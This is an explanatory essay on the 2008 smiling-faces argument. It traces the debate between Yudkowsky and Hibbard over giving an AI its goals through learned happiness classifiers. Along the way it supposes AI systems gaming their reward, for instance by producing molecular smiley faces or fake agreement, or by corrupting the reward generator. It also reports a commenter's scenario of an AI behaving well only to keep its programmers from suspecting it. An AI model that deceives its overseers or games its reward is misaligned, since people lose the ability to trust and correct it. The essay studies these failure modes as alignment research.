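# The 2008 smiling-faces argument about teaching an AI concepts from labelled examples

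## The proposal the argument was aimed at

The smiling-faces argument is about giving an artificial intelligence (AI) its goals by showing it examples of what people want and letting it learn the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, California, developed the argument between 2006 and 2008. He held that a machine trained on examples of smiling people could learn a rule that fits every example but differs from what its makers meant. A powerful enough machine acting on that rule might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

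The argument targeted a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He proposed making future machines safe by teaching them to recognize human happiness and rewarding them for causing it. The proposal combines two kinds of machine learning, and following the dispute requires a rough understanding of both.

### Learning from labels and learning from reward

In supervised learning, a person gives a program examples together with the right answers. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts photographs of faces into smiling and not smiling. She collects 200 photographs and labels each one "smile" or "no smile". Each photograph with its label is a labelled example. The program's answers depend on a large set of adjustable numbers. It computes an answer for a photograph, compares that answer with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error.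 After many rounds she has a classifier, a procedure that gives one of the two answers for any photograph, including one that nobody has labelled.

A perfect score on the labelled photographs proves very little. Yudkowsky points out in *Magical Categories* that the network may simply have memorized the answer for each one. So the trainer uses only 100 of her 200 photographs for training and keeps the other 100 as a held-out test set. If the network also does well on those, it has learned something that carries over to new photographs. However, both halves come from the same collection, so a good score is evidence that the network will do well on similar photographs but doesn't guarantee anything about very different ones.

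In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high reward. It needs no list of right answers. A program learning chess might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. It starts with more or less random moves and gradually favours those that tend to lead to wins. But it receives a single reward after perhaps forty moves, and has to work out which of them led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Hibbard (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, argued that brains solve it by building a simulation of the world, in which they can trace causes to effects.

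Hibbard took reinforcement learning to cover far more than any particular program. In a message of June 2006, he counted evolution and the scientific method as examples, since survival and reproduction reinforce mutations and successful predictions reinforce theories. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he wrote that he valued the framework because it separates a machine's motives from its means. The reward determines the machine's goal, and he deliberately left open how the learning algorithm would achieve it.

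In chess, the reward comes from the rules, which define a win. No such rules define human happiness, so Hibbard proposed using a classifier to supply the reward.

### Hibbard's two steps

The proposal appeared in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a three-page column in the journal *Computer Graphics*. The column usually covered visualization, but Hibbard devoted this one to machine intelligence. It condensed a book draft, *Götterdämmerung* (Hibbard, 2001), which survives in a version from April 2001. Hibbard expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected them in about thirty. He expected machines much more intelligent than people to follow soon after. He thought people would understand these machines about as well as pets understand people, which would make the machines' goals very important.

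Hibbard wanted its basic emotion to be unconditional love for all humans. "Emotion" is less loose here than it sounds: he used the word for the values that reinforce learning, which in animals include eating and avoiding pain. The construction goes like this:

1. Build relatively simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire what they have learned into more complex machines as the source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy.

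The output of a trained recognizer becomes the reward for a much more capable learner. Hibbard gave no formula, but in a crude version the recognizer would look at a person and return +1 for "happy" or −1 for "unhappy", and the larger machine would adjust its behaviour to get more +1s. "Hard-wire" means that the recognizer stays fixed after its training, even as the larger machine keeps learning.

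Step 1 can fairly be read as supervised learning, although the column does not use that phrase. Hibbard wrote in 2004 that supervised learning could create static versions of these abilities, and on 7 June 2006 he described the 2001 idea in the same terms. A week later he qualified this, saying that by "supervised" he had meant reinforcement by outside trainers, with no commitment to neural networks.

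Besides smiles, Hibbard's column proposed that the machines learn to predict future human happiness and use the predictions as values, and that they do the same with measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing everything to one number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average through the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted the machines to act like a mother who values each child and puts her effort where it is needed. He also wanted them to have no interests of their own. He thought even a wish for human company was risky, because people might want to be left alone.

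Yudkowsky's quotations leave out part of the proposal. The passage in his book chapter stops after the prediction of future happiness, just before health and wealth. The excerpt at the head of *Magical Categories* is shorter and leaves out prediction too. A reader who knows the proposal only from its critic will think it cruder than it was. The omissions may matter less to the argument itself, because predicted happiness is still happiness as some learned recognizer defines it, and health and wealth need definitions too. The extra measures give the machine more targets without showing that any of them is the right one.

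### Why learning looked better than laws

The best-known alternative in 2001 was Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which he introduced in fiction in 1942. The first forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Hibbard thought any such list was hopeless, because laws are ambiguous and applying them takes judgement, which is why human societies have judges. He compared a machine far cleverer than the people who drafted its rules to a "super-intelligent lawyer" hunting for loopholes.

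He tied this to the history of his field. Expert systems, programs that reason from long lists of hand-written rules, had in his view failed as a route to intelligence, and he thought rules for good behaviour would fail in the same way. Researchers were turning to machines that learn. A machine can learn to recognise a happy face from examples even if nobody can write down what makes a face look happy, and a machine whose goal is human happiness has no reason to search for loopholes. This second point is the scheme's main attraction, but it holds only if the machine's goal is happiness itself and not something that resembled happiness during training.

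Step 1 also seemed plausible. *Computers Seeing People*, a survey from about the same time, covered machines that recognize people, follow their gaze and interpret their facial expressions and gestures. Hibbard thought the politics were manageable too. He compared a legal requirement that machines love humans to safety regulations on cars and household chemicals, which people accept because the regulations make those products serve them better.

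### Yudkowsky and "Friendly AI"

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its central concern was what he called Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he used the term for a benevolent artificial mind and set out to describe the design features that would produce one. The word "Friendly" therefore refers to what a system's goals lead it to do, so a machine with pleasant manners could fail to be Friendly. The two men used the word in this sense in 2006, when they argued over whether some imagined disaster was a "failure of intelligence" or a "failure of friendliness".

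By then Yudkowsky had given up his own early design. In June 2006 he wrote that he could not think offhand of a positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. He and Hibbard both expected machines more intelligent than people, thought such machines could be very dangerous, and wanted to make them safe by giving them the right motives. They disagreed about whether training on human reactions could do that.

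### From the 2001 column to the 2008 essay

*The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's dated list of his writings, places the column in February 2001. It also records his criticism of the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI in May 2003 and of its theory of "collective volition" in December 2005. Hibbard was therefore the first to criticize the other side, and he did so before the quarrel of 2006. At a symposium in October 2004, he presented a revised design in which the AI keeps learning to recognize happiness from human agreement, instead of its recognition staying fixed.

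On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky posted drafts of two chapters to several mailing lists and asked for reports of gross mistakes (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*). He had written them for a volume on global catastrophic risks that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. One chapter was about cognitive biases. The other was about AI and quoted Hibbard's 2001 passage as an example of technical failure. The economist Robin Hanson read both, and he praised the chapter on biases but was less enthusiastic about the one on AI (Hanson 2006, *Two draft papers*).

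Hibbard answered within a day, in a thread with the subject line "Re: Two draft papers". On 5 June he objected to the critique and asked Yudkowsky to address the 2004 paper. Yudkowsky explained on 6 June how he had chosen the passage. The volume's editors wanted him to quote named people, but most of the statements he had in mind came from conversations or e-mail lists, and he thought it unfair to hold those to the standard of published work. So he had read Hibbard's book online and then searched Hibbard's articles for a citable version of the same idea. He described the source as a peer-reviewed AI journal, which seems generous because it was a column in a computer graphics publication.

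On 7 June Hibbard went further and repudiated the hard-wiring, though he still held that long-term human happiness should be the basic reward. Yudkowsky replied at length on 12 June. He said he would keep the 2001 quotation because he had found no paragraph in the later papers that introduced the idea as clearly to an outsider. He would add a footnote about the revision, though he thought the change made no important difference. Hibbard sent a last long rebuttal on 15 June.

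The AI chapter then went through at least one more draft, dated 31 August (Yudkowsky 2006). Oxford University Press published the volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), on 3 July 2008. The chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), is on pages 308 to 345. Yudkowsky's blog essay *Magical Categories*, the version most people now read, followed on 24 August 2008, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Magical Categories*, a notice from a later group re-reading of his posts.

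The "2008 argument" is named for its publication date, but most of its content dates from 2006. The sentence about a galaxy tiled with smiley faces was already in the draft of early June 2006, since Hibbard quoted it in his first reply. Yudkowsky's message of 12 June contains much of the later essay almost word for word, including the two lists of imaginary data, one for training and one for the machine to encounter after it has become superintelligent. The message also says that no picture carries a hidden tag marking it as a good example, and distinguishes telling two pictures apart from sorting them the way a person would want. For the essay, he replaced the dogs in his lists with frowns.

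The phrase "magical categories" and the term "unnatural category" seem to be new in 2008, since neither is in the June message. Yudkowsky uses "unnatural category" in the essay for a concept whose boundary depends on what people value. According to the re-reading notice, he had already titled the previous post in the series *Unnatural Categories*.

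## The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky never set the argument out as a list. In *Magical Categories* he mixes it with a story about army tanks, a calculation about images and some sharp remarks about Hibbard. Without these, it has five premises:

1. Labels settle only the cases that somebody has labelled.
2. Many different concepts agree with all of those labels.
3. The learner's inductive bias picks among these concepts. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples equally well.
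4. The boundary that the designers intend depends partly on values that played no role in the labelling, so those values left no trace in the data.
5. A powerful system reaches cases unlike the training data, and it seeks them out when they score well.

The conclusion is that the system acts on a concept other than the intended one.

Premises 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, but they don't yield the conclusion alone, because the learner's bias could still match what the designers had in mind. Premise 4 is meant to show that such a match is unlikely, and premise 5 that a mismatch would be disastrous. The argument is therefore about what is likely, though Yudkowsky's wording varied in strength. In the book chapter he only asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecular smiley faces, a question Hibbard quoted in his reply. In the essay Yudkowsky wrote as if he had asserted that it would,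 saying that Hibbard's AI "ends up tiling the galaxy".

### Two small datasets

The essay's main illustration uses eleven training items. Three are smiles, labelled positive. The other eight, labelled negative, are four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. The AI then becomes a superintelligence and meets eleven new, unlabelled items: a smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories (microscopic factories that assemble things from molecules) and two molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky gives two ways of sorting all 22.

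| Items | Label in training | Sorting the designers want | Rival sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles | smile | smile | smile |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, boat, car | not a smile | not a smile | not a smile |
| 1 new smile | none | smile | smile |
| 2 new frowns, 2 new cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | none | not a smile | not a smile |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | none | not a smile | smile |

Both sortings get every training item right. The designers' rule might be "a person smiling", and the rival might be "two eyes above an upturned curve". A real smiling face satisfies both, and no training item satisfies only one. All 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 ways of sorting eleven new items into two piles are compatible with the labels, and for real photographs the number of possible concepts is vastly greater.

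Most of the 2,048 sortings are silly. One of them counts a single cat and a single galaxy as the only new smiles. No practical learner would choose it, but the labels don't rule it out, so the learner's reason for avoiding it has to come from somewhere else, which is premise 3. The AI's choice of sorting is, in Yudkowsky's words, "a property of how the AI performs induction", while the correct sorting depends on the preferences of the people who built it. The labels make the two match on eleven items, but they can differ on the rest.

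An obvious fix is to add smiley faces to the negative examples. This handles smiley faces, but Yudkowsky also mentions a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face, and a tiny agent with a "happiness counter" set to an enormous number. Designers can supply negative examples only for cases they have thought of, so he called the problem "unpatchable", though he denied that it was unsolvable. He said deeper approaches existed but left them out of the essay. He also gave no evidence on how well a few negative examples would generalize to cases nobody listed. A learner that has seen dolls, statues and cartoons labelled "not a smile" might well reject the tiny sculpture too, depending on its inductive bias, but this would have to be tested.

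Premise 4 claims more than that examples are scarce. Yudkowsky compares the labels to a shadow that the intended concept casts on the data. A person's judgement determines whether she labels a photograph "smile", and the learner tries to infer that judgement from the labels. It can't recover a consideration that never affected any label. People who label ordinary snapshots don't have to decide about molecular sculptures, so whatever would make them reject one has no effect on the labels.

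On his account, she would reject one because she doesn't want an AI to make such things. Someone sorting paintings might readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. So whether a picture of a smile counts as a smile depends on the purpose of the sorting. Technology also keeps producing borderline cases that no earlier labeller faced. Life support, for example, produced cases on the border between living and dead.

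### The tank classifier

Yudkowsky told a story, already well known in the field, to show that such mismatches happen in practice. The US Army wants a neural network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on 50 of each until it gets them all right, and it then gets the 100 they held back right as well. They hand it to the Pentagon, whose own tests show it doing no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

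The held-out photographs did not reveal the problem because they had the same flaw. A held-out test can detect memorization, but not reliance on a feature that correlates with the label throughout the collection. The test's statistical guarantee covers only independent draws from the same source, so it did not cover the Pentagon's photographs.

Yudkowsky presented this as a parable that might or might not be fact. In a footnote to the chapter, which he repeated in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he said he could not find a first-hand report and cited two earlier tellings. Fraser (1998) tells much the same story, including the held-back photographs, which in his version are kept in a vault. In a 2000 neural-network tutorial by Philippe Crochat and Daniel Franklin, Soviet tanks appear in sunshine and American tanks under cloud.

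The essayist Gwern Branwen and several others spent years looking for a primary source. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen concludes that the story as usually told never happened. Nearly every detail changes between versions, including the decade, the army, the weather, the kind of photograph and the number of pictures. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 2011 that the real difference was in how someone had developed two rolls of film. One of Branwen's informants heard the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two well-known critics of AI, put the tanks in sunshine in a 1992 article, while Fraser put them under cloud. The Dreyfus article called the story a "legend", in a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Detecting Tanks*, but Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year left that word out.

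Branwen does find a probable origin for the story. In 1962–63 Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered classifier to recognize tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to make the final reports classified. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky in an e-mail of February 2013, well after the essay, that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks. He objected that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He didn't mention that anyone had checked this. Branwen suggests that as people repeated the objection, they came to report it as a finding.

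This is plausible, but nobody has shown that Fredkin was describing Kanal's project. Fredkin remembered a trained "random net", whereas Kanal wrote that his group set the weights by statistical estimation instead of iterative training. If it was the same project, Fredkin may well have been wrong about it, since the group was already working on ways to remove overall brightness from the images.

The argument doesn't depend on the story being true, because two rules can agree on 200 photographs and disagree on the next one. The story shows how competent people can miss this, but a documented case shows it better. Branwen reproduces one from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a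 map of which parts of each image influenced its answers showed that it was relying on the bubbles rather than the insects.

But the legend does distort the argument in one way, by making total failure look typical. Branwen thinks dataset bias is real but exaggerated by the story. Ordinary held-out tests caught most of the true cases he collected. He also cites a 2011 comparison by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a classifier was trained to find cars in one collection of photographs and its accuracy fell from 57% to 36% on another. The drop was substantial, but the classifier had still learned something about cars.

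The tank story is also an imperfect match for the smiling faces. It illustrates premises 1 to 3 and the danger of a change in circumstances, but not premise 4, the claim that the intended boundary depends on values the labels never reflected. Everyone agreed about which photographs contained tanks, so researchers could have fixed the classifier by photographing scenes with and without tanks in both kinds of weather.

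### Good behaviour while the system is weak

The tank network also had no influence over the weather. Premise 5 adds that Yudkowsky's AI does change its circumstances as it becomes more capable. The 2008 chapter describes a developmental stage, when the programmers are cleverer than the AI and can change its code, and a later stage when they are not. In the developmental stage the AI can't build molecular smiley faces. It can get smiles only by doing the tasks that people set it, so it does them. A system that aimed at human happiness would do the same, and the two would pass the same tests. Later the AI has its own nanotechnology, and tiny smiley faces become far easier to produce than smiling people, so the best way to achieve the same goal is now very different.

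This explanation doesn't require the AI to deceive anyone, though a reader commenting under Yudkowsky's essay thought deception would soon become its main motive. If the AI values every smile equally, even a short period of mass production would bring far more smiles than it could get by pleasing its programmers. Once it recognized this, it would behave well mainly to keep them from suspecting anything. It might, for instance, avoid producing smiles in visibly disturbing ways. The commenter's version makes the problem worse, but it also requires the AI to foresee its later powers and predict how its makers would react. In Yudkowsky's version, even a system with no foresight would look well behaved while it was weak.

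The philosopher Colin Allen objected to the jump between the two stages. In a response printed with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, he complained that Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to superhuman intelligence without indicating how the transition occurs. He also objected to the tank story, which he remembered hearing more than 25 years earlier.

The complaint about the jump has some force. If the system's powers grew slowly, its odd preferences should show up while they were still harmless. A household robot's makers might catch it holding drawings of smiley faces up to its own camera, and could then label those drawings and train it again. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* makes a similar point about biased data in general, that the mistakes a system makes in use provide fresh counterexamples for its next round of training. Yudkowsky answers in the chapter that nobody could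 modify a superhumanly intelligent AI without its consent, so any correction has to come earlier. The argument is therefore strongest if new options open up abruptly, and weaker if there is a long period in which the system can already do strange things but people can still correct it.

### A perfect classifier with the wrong target

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard the point he has disputed so far and supposes that the AI has learned a concept covering exactly the human facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. This AI rejects molecular smiley faces, and while it is weak, it again gets smiles by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, Yudkowsky writes, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

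This failure differs from the molecular case, where the system has the wrong concept of a smile. Here the system has the right concept, but its designers have given it the wrong target. They cared about smiles because smiles are a sign of happiness, and the system produces smiles without happiness. Better labels might fix the molecular case, but they can't help with this one, since the classifier already makes no mistakes. Only the last of the five premises applies, because the trouble comes from a powerful system searching for whatever scores well.

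The chapter names two broad kinds of error. In Allen's summary, a "philosophical failure" means choosing the wrong target, and a "technical failure" means wrongly assuming that a system will work well outside the contexts where people tested it. Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as his example of technical failure. He didn't classify the wired-up faces, but they seem closer to a philosophical failure.

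How well this second case works against Hibbard depends on what the labels are meant to mark. Yudkowsky's datasets are about smiles, whereas Hibbard wanted machines that recognize happiness, and used faces, voices and body language as evidence of it. A face wired into a smile is a correct positive if the labels mark smiling, but a false positive if they mark happiness. The false positive would be another example of a learned concept that differs from the intended one. Hibbard could therefore say that his recognizer, if it worked as he hoped, would not classify that face as happy. But it would also have to distinguish happiness from every outward sign of it that a powerful system could manufacture, which is much harder than classifying faces in photographs.

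Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's 2004 revision, which relied on human agreement, had the same weakness. He predicted that the AI would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make. The example combines both failures. The copies resemble programmers only by the AI's own standard, so its concept of a programmer is wrong. Agreement is also a poor target, since a machine can produce it without making anyone happy.

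Branwen regards wrong targets as the greater danger. A network that reads bubbles does its job badly, so its owners have good reason to notice. He argues that when the reward is mistaken, improving the algorithm makes the system more useless or more dangerous, and extra data does not help.

### The two fallacies

Yudkowsky also wanted to explain why a capable scientist would find the molecular smiley faces absurd, and he named two mistakes. The first is to underestimate the complexity of a concept that people have developed for the sake of something they value. Its borders depend on many values, and new kinds of case may require moral reasoning on the spot. People do this reasoning without noticing it. A molecular smiley face is so obviously not a smile to Hibbard that it doesn't occur to him that his judgment involved anything complicated. People also never go through all the borderline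 cases, so they don't discover how many considerations they would use to decide them. As a result, they think a machine could learn the concept from a modest set of examples.

Yudkowsky called the second mistake anthropomorphic optimism. When Hibbard thinks of ways to use the word "smile", he looks for options that he would rank highly. Extending the word to molecular smiley faces would rank very low, since it would ruin his purpose for the word. It therefore seems stupid to him, and he expects a superintelligence to be too clever to do it. But it is stupid only relative to his purpose, so an AI that doesn't share that purpose has no such reason to avoid it.

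The "magical categories" of the title are simple words, such as "good" or "smile", that are supposed to convey everything the designer wants from the machine. Yudkowsky took the reliance on such words to show that people misunderstand the task. He thought the real difficulty was communicating a boundary that the designers haven't fully worked out themselves, whereas beginners imagine that they have to force an AI to obey them against its own desires.

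This diagnosis is shrewd, and the first fallacy in particular is easy to notice in oneself. But explaining why someone might wrongly reject a conclusion is not evidence that the conclusion is true. Hibbard also had a more specific reason for rejecting the conclusion, because he thought any machine able to take over a galaxy would be at least as good as a person at telling a smiley face from a human face.

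## Would a superintelligence make so simple a mistake?

In his public reply to the draft chapter, Hibbard argued that the smiling-faces story contradicted itself, because it required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even the simple neural networks of 2006 could learn that difference, and that face-recognition systems were already picking out particular people in surveillance video. He accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

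On 7 June 2006, Hibbard pressed Yudkowsky to say whether reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence or at friendliness. He said that the tank network had failed at intelligence. The smiley-face AI was meant to fail at friendliness, he argued, but did so only because one part of a brilliant system, the part that recognizes people and their emotions, was absurdly stupid. Yudkowsky answered that he was talking about friendliness, though he also doubted that reinforcement learning was enough for intelligence. Hibbard replied that there was then nothing to worry about, since an unintelligent system is no threat. That was a fair reply to Yudkowsky's doubts, but the smiley-face argument doesn't depend on them. It requires only a powerful system, however built, whose goal comes from a learned classifier.

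### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky's main reply distinguishes two abilities that "recognize" can refer to, telling things apart and classifying them. Hibbard had said that a future recognizer would not fail at discriminations that are trivial for people. Yudkowsky agreed, and thought discrimination was even easier than Hibbard suggested. A computer stores two different photographs as different strings of ones and zeros, so a program can tell them apart by comparing the strings, without identifying what either one shows. Classifying photographs means sorting them into groups, and the right group for each one depends on what somebody wants the groups for.

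He made the point by reversing the tank story. Suppose the user wants a network that can tell sunny days from cloudy ones. She trains it on the same photographs with the same labels, but with a slightly different learning algorithm, and finds that it has learned to detect tanks. She might complain that a really intelligent machine would know a cloudy day from a sunny one, but this network would have been a success in the original story. It counts as a failure here only because the user wants something different.

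Yudkowsky concluded that even a neural network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake on the same examples. This is too strong as a prediction, because a bigger or better learner may learn a different rule. But the photographs don't guarantee that the new rule would be closer to the one the user intended.

The distinction answers Hibbard's charge as he first put it. A machine can see every difference between a smiley face and a person and still count both as smiles. But knowing how people would sort the cases is a third ability, between the two that Yudkowsky described. A machine that could outmanoeuvre the whole human race would presumably be good at predicting people, and it could predict that they would not call a molecular smiley face a happy person. It then matters whether this knowledge affects the machine's goal.

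In Hibbard's 2001 design, the recognizer stays fixed, so nothing the larger machine learns later can correct it. Suppose the recognizer returns +1 for a molecular smiley face. The larger machine may later fully understand that people would be horrified, but the recognizer will go on returning +1. The system could have both the power to control the galaxy and the bad classification without contradiction, because they belong to different parts of it. Yudkowsky had made the same point on 6 June, when he wrote that "The AI *is* the code" and that nobody hands the AI its code to inspect and return if it does the wrong thing.

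In his first message, Hibbard defended the fixed design by saying that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a person, and that Yudkowsky should not assume a poor implementation. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard he could claim that Friendly AI requires only a computer program, and leave the choice of program as an implementation issue. He also objected to the word "accurate" because it suggests that the right answer is in the data. He preferred to say that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do", and Hibbard agreed that this wording was better.

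Hibbard's other answer was that a superintelligence with a fixed recognizer might still improve it. It might see that people would be happier in new physical forms and modify itself so that it would still recognize them as human. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was imagining himself in the machine's place, and this seems right. A machine that judges every plan by its present recognizer has a reason to change that recognizer only if the recognizer gives the change a high score. Hibbard had moved on from the fixed design. On 15 June he wrote that he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

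### The argument from human agreement

The case Hibbard did want to defend starts from the fact that people classify most things alike, though they disagree about borderline cases, and rely on this agreement to understand one another. He wrote that people agree almost unanimously about what counts as a human, and a molecular smiley face doesn't. Human brains learn these shared classifications, and he believed that brains work by reinforcement learning, through algorithms nobody yet knew. A machine at least as intelligent could therefore learn them too, provided it was rewarded for classifying things as people do. It would then understand what people mean as well as they understand one another. He granted that no machine could match everyone on the ambiguous cases, since people disagree about them.

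Hibbard insisted that the failure of one kind of neural network proved nothing against his proposal, since he had never committed to a learning algorithm. Yudkowsky objected that Hibbard had not shown a single algorithm free of the problem. Both were right, because leaving the algorithm open meant that the tank story did not refute the proposal, but also that Hibbard could not promise how the unknown algorithm would sort new cases.

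Yudkowsky had raised the idea behind the smiley faces before the 2006 draft. In May 2003, on the same mailing list, he objected to a reward for happy faces, voices and body language, saying that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy it. Hibbard replied that only a crude stimulus-response loop would behave like that, since an intelligent mind judges its actions by their long-term effects. He said that a baby loves its mother because of touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and that as the baby learns, these simple values become connected to a much richer set of values about her. He added that he greatly valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

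This is a good example because it shows that a learner can start from crude rewards and end up caring about something much closer to what those rewards stand for. But it comes from a single species. In his 2004 paper, Hibbard stressed, following the AI researcher Eric Baum, that evolution had given human brains prior biases about the world, and that designers would have to give an artificial brain its own. A child may come to sort things as her parents do partly because she has the same kind of brain. If so, people's ability to reach agreement by reinforcement learning doesn't show that a machine with different biases would come to agree with them. The machine would need enough feedback to make up for the difference.

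### A recognizer that keeps learning

Hibbard's 2004 design was meant to provide that feedback. It has two layers, each with its own reward:

1. One set of processes learns to recognize humans and their happiness. Its reward is agreement from people.
2. Another set learns how to act in the world. Its reward is human happiness, as the first set currently defines it.

Hibbard did not describe a procedure, but one could work like this. The machine shows people a scene it has classified as happy, they say it isn't, and the recognizer adjusts. From then on, the part of the machine that chooses actions gets no reward for producing such scenes. Hibbard said he made the change because the world would keep changing, especially under the influence of intelligent machines, and a recognizer that stopped learning would go out of date.

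The paper also refined the reward. The machine would give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that it didn't pursue immediate pleasure that led to later misery, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would keep counting people after their deaths, at the most unhappy value possible, so that it could gain nothing by killing unhappy people. In June 2006 Hibbard worked these features into a six-point scenario and challenged Yudkowsky to show how it would fail, and Yudkowsky compared the features to deck chairs on the Titanic.

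Yudkowsky thought the two-layer design would fail in the same way as the old one. His message of 12 June gives the example of tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which the machine's learned concept of agreement may well include. If the machine's intelligence alone isn't enough for it to recognize that a smiley face is a bad example of happiness, it isn't enough for it to recognize that a speaker is a bad example of agreement either. His later essay uses mass-produced programmers in place of the speakers.

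Hibbard's wording makes this worse. The agreement comes from "the currently recognized set of humans", so the recognizer decides whose agreement counts. If it counted the speakers as human, their approval would reinforce the definition that had let them in, and real people would have less and less influence. Yudkowsky had given a similar warning on 6 June, writing that a vast number of smiley faces would outweigh the programmers' "frantic frowns". Hibbard could answer that people agree almost unanimously about who is human, so the recognizer would never admit a speaker. This is plausible as long as real people supply most of the feedback.

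Still, Yudkowsky was wrong to see "no relevant difference" between the designs. His two lists of smiles and frowns contain molecular smiley faces that nobody has labelled. A recognizer that keeps asking people can get those labels, if it asks before the machine builds the faces in large numbers. Continued learning therefore helps with accidental errors that come to light one at a time, but not once the machine can manufacture the feedback or change the people who give it. The reward would encourage the acting layer to do so, because it would earn more if people came to call something easy to produce "happiness".

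Hibbard's later work suggests that he came to take this danger seriously. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes a design with many safeguards. He made the utility function, the rule by which an AI scores possible outcomes, more elaborate to address "corruption of the reward generator". Another safeguard filters out actions that would corrupt the reward generator, and a third reduces the AI's motive to modify its own program. He wrote that experience suggests simple designs won't work, that his own complex proposal probably contained errors, and that there was very little prospect of proving it ethical.

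### Knowing what people want and not caring

Another participant in the 2006 discussion, Robin Lee Powell, raised a different objection, suggesting that an AI pursuing human happiness would switch on people's pleasure centres and leave them on. Hibbard answered that he meant long-term life satisfaction, which most people associate with love, activity, meaningful work and good conversation. They would not recognize it in someone in permanent ecstasy, and neither would the machine. If Powell could see that people would not want their pleasure centres left on, why would a machine that understood people as well as he did do it anyway?

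Powell said that he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI cared only about what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that the machine would take what people say into account, because it is a very important part of how they express their emotions. This is a reasonable amendment, but it shifts the question from what the machine knows to what it counts as happiness. If protests lower the score, the machine has a reason to avoid them, either by respecting people's wishes or by making people unable to protest.

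In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, put Powell's answer in the form people now usually quote: the genie knows, but doesn't care. He was responding to Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, who had argued that a machine that couldn't distinguish pleasing people from putting them on a drug drip would be too confused about everything else to be dangerous.

Bensinger replied that programmers write goals into an early, limited system, which he called the seed, before it improves itself into a superintelligence. The superintelligence may understand human values better than its makers do, but it acts on the goals it started with, and the makers can't go back and ask it how they should have written them. They can't avoid this problem by telling the seed to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to work them out. The seed has to follow that instruction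 before it is clever, so the programmers must already have told it, in terms it can use, what would count as the right values.

This shows that understanding would not automatically make a superintelligence safe, but not that directing a machine towards what people mean is as hard as writing out human values in full. Bensinger gave several reasons why it might be, including that meaning may be as messy as value, but he did not claim to have settled the question. He also assumed that the goals come first and the understanding later, which became controversial again with GPT-4.

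### Loosemore's reply and the machine that checks

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) took Hibbard's side and went further. The "nanny" is an AI that puts everyone on a dopamine drip to maximize human pleasure. Loosemore named Yudkowsky's example the "Smiley Tiling Berserker". He thought such scenarios seemed plausible only because their inventors had in mind one kind of machine, which stores its knowledge as explicit statements, writes its goals in the same form, and searches for the plan with the highest expected score. He claimed that people also assume, without noticing, a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine that has reached a conclusion can't consider that its reasoning might have gone wrong, even when its engineers tell it so.

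But a superintelligence would know that it is fallible. Its concepts have vague edges, its probabilities may be off, and it has to cut its searches short. Loosemore concluded that the machine would contain a contradiction and would probably redesign itself to remove it. He recommended a different architecture, in which huge numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once, so no single goal statement could override everything else. He remarked that nobody had built a human-level machine of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion people were examples of the other kind. This shows that his preferred kind of mind is possible, but it is weak evidence about which kind engineers will build.

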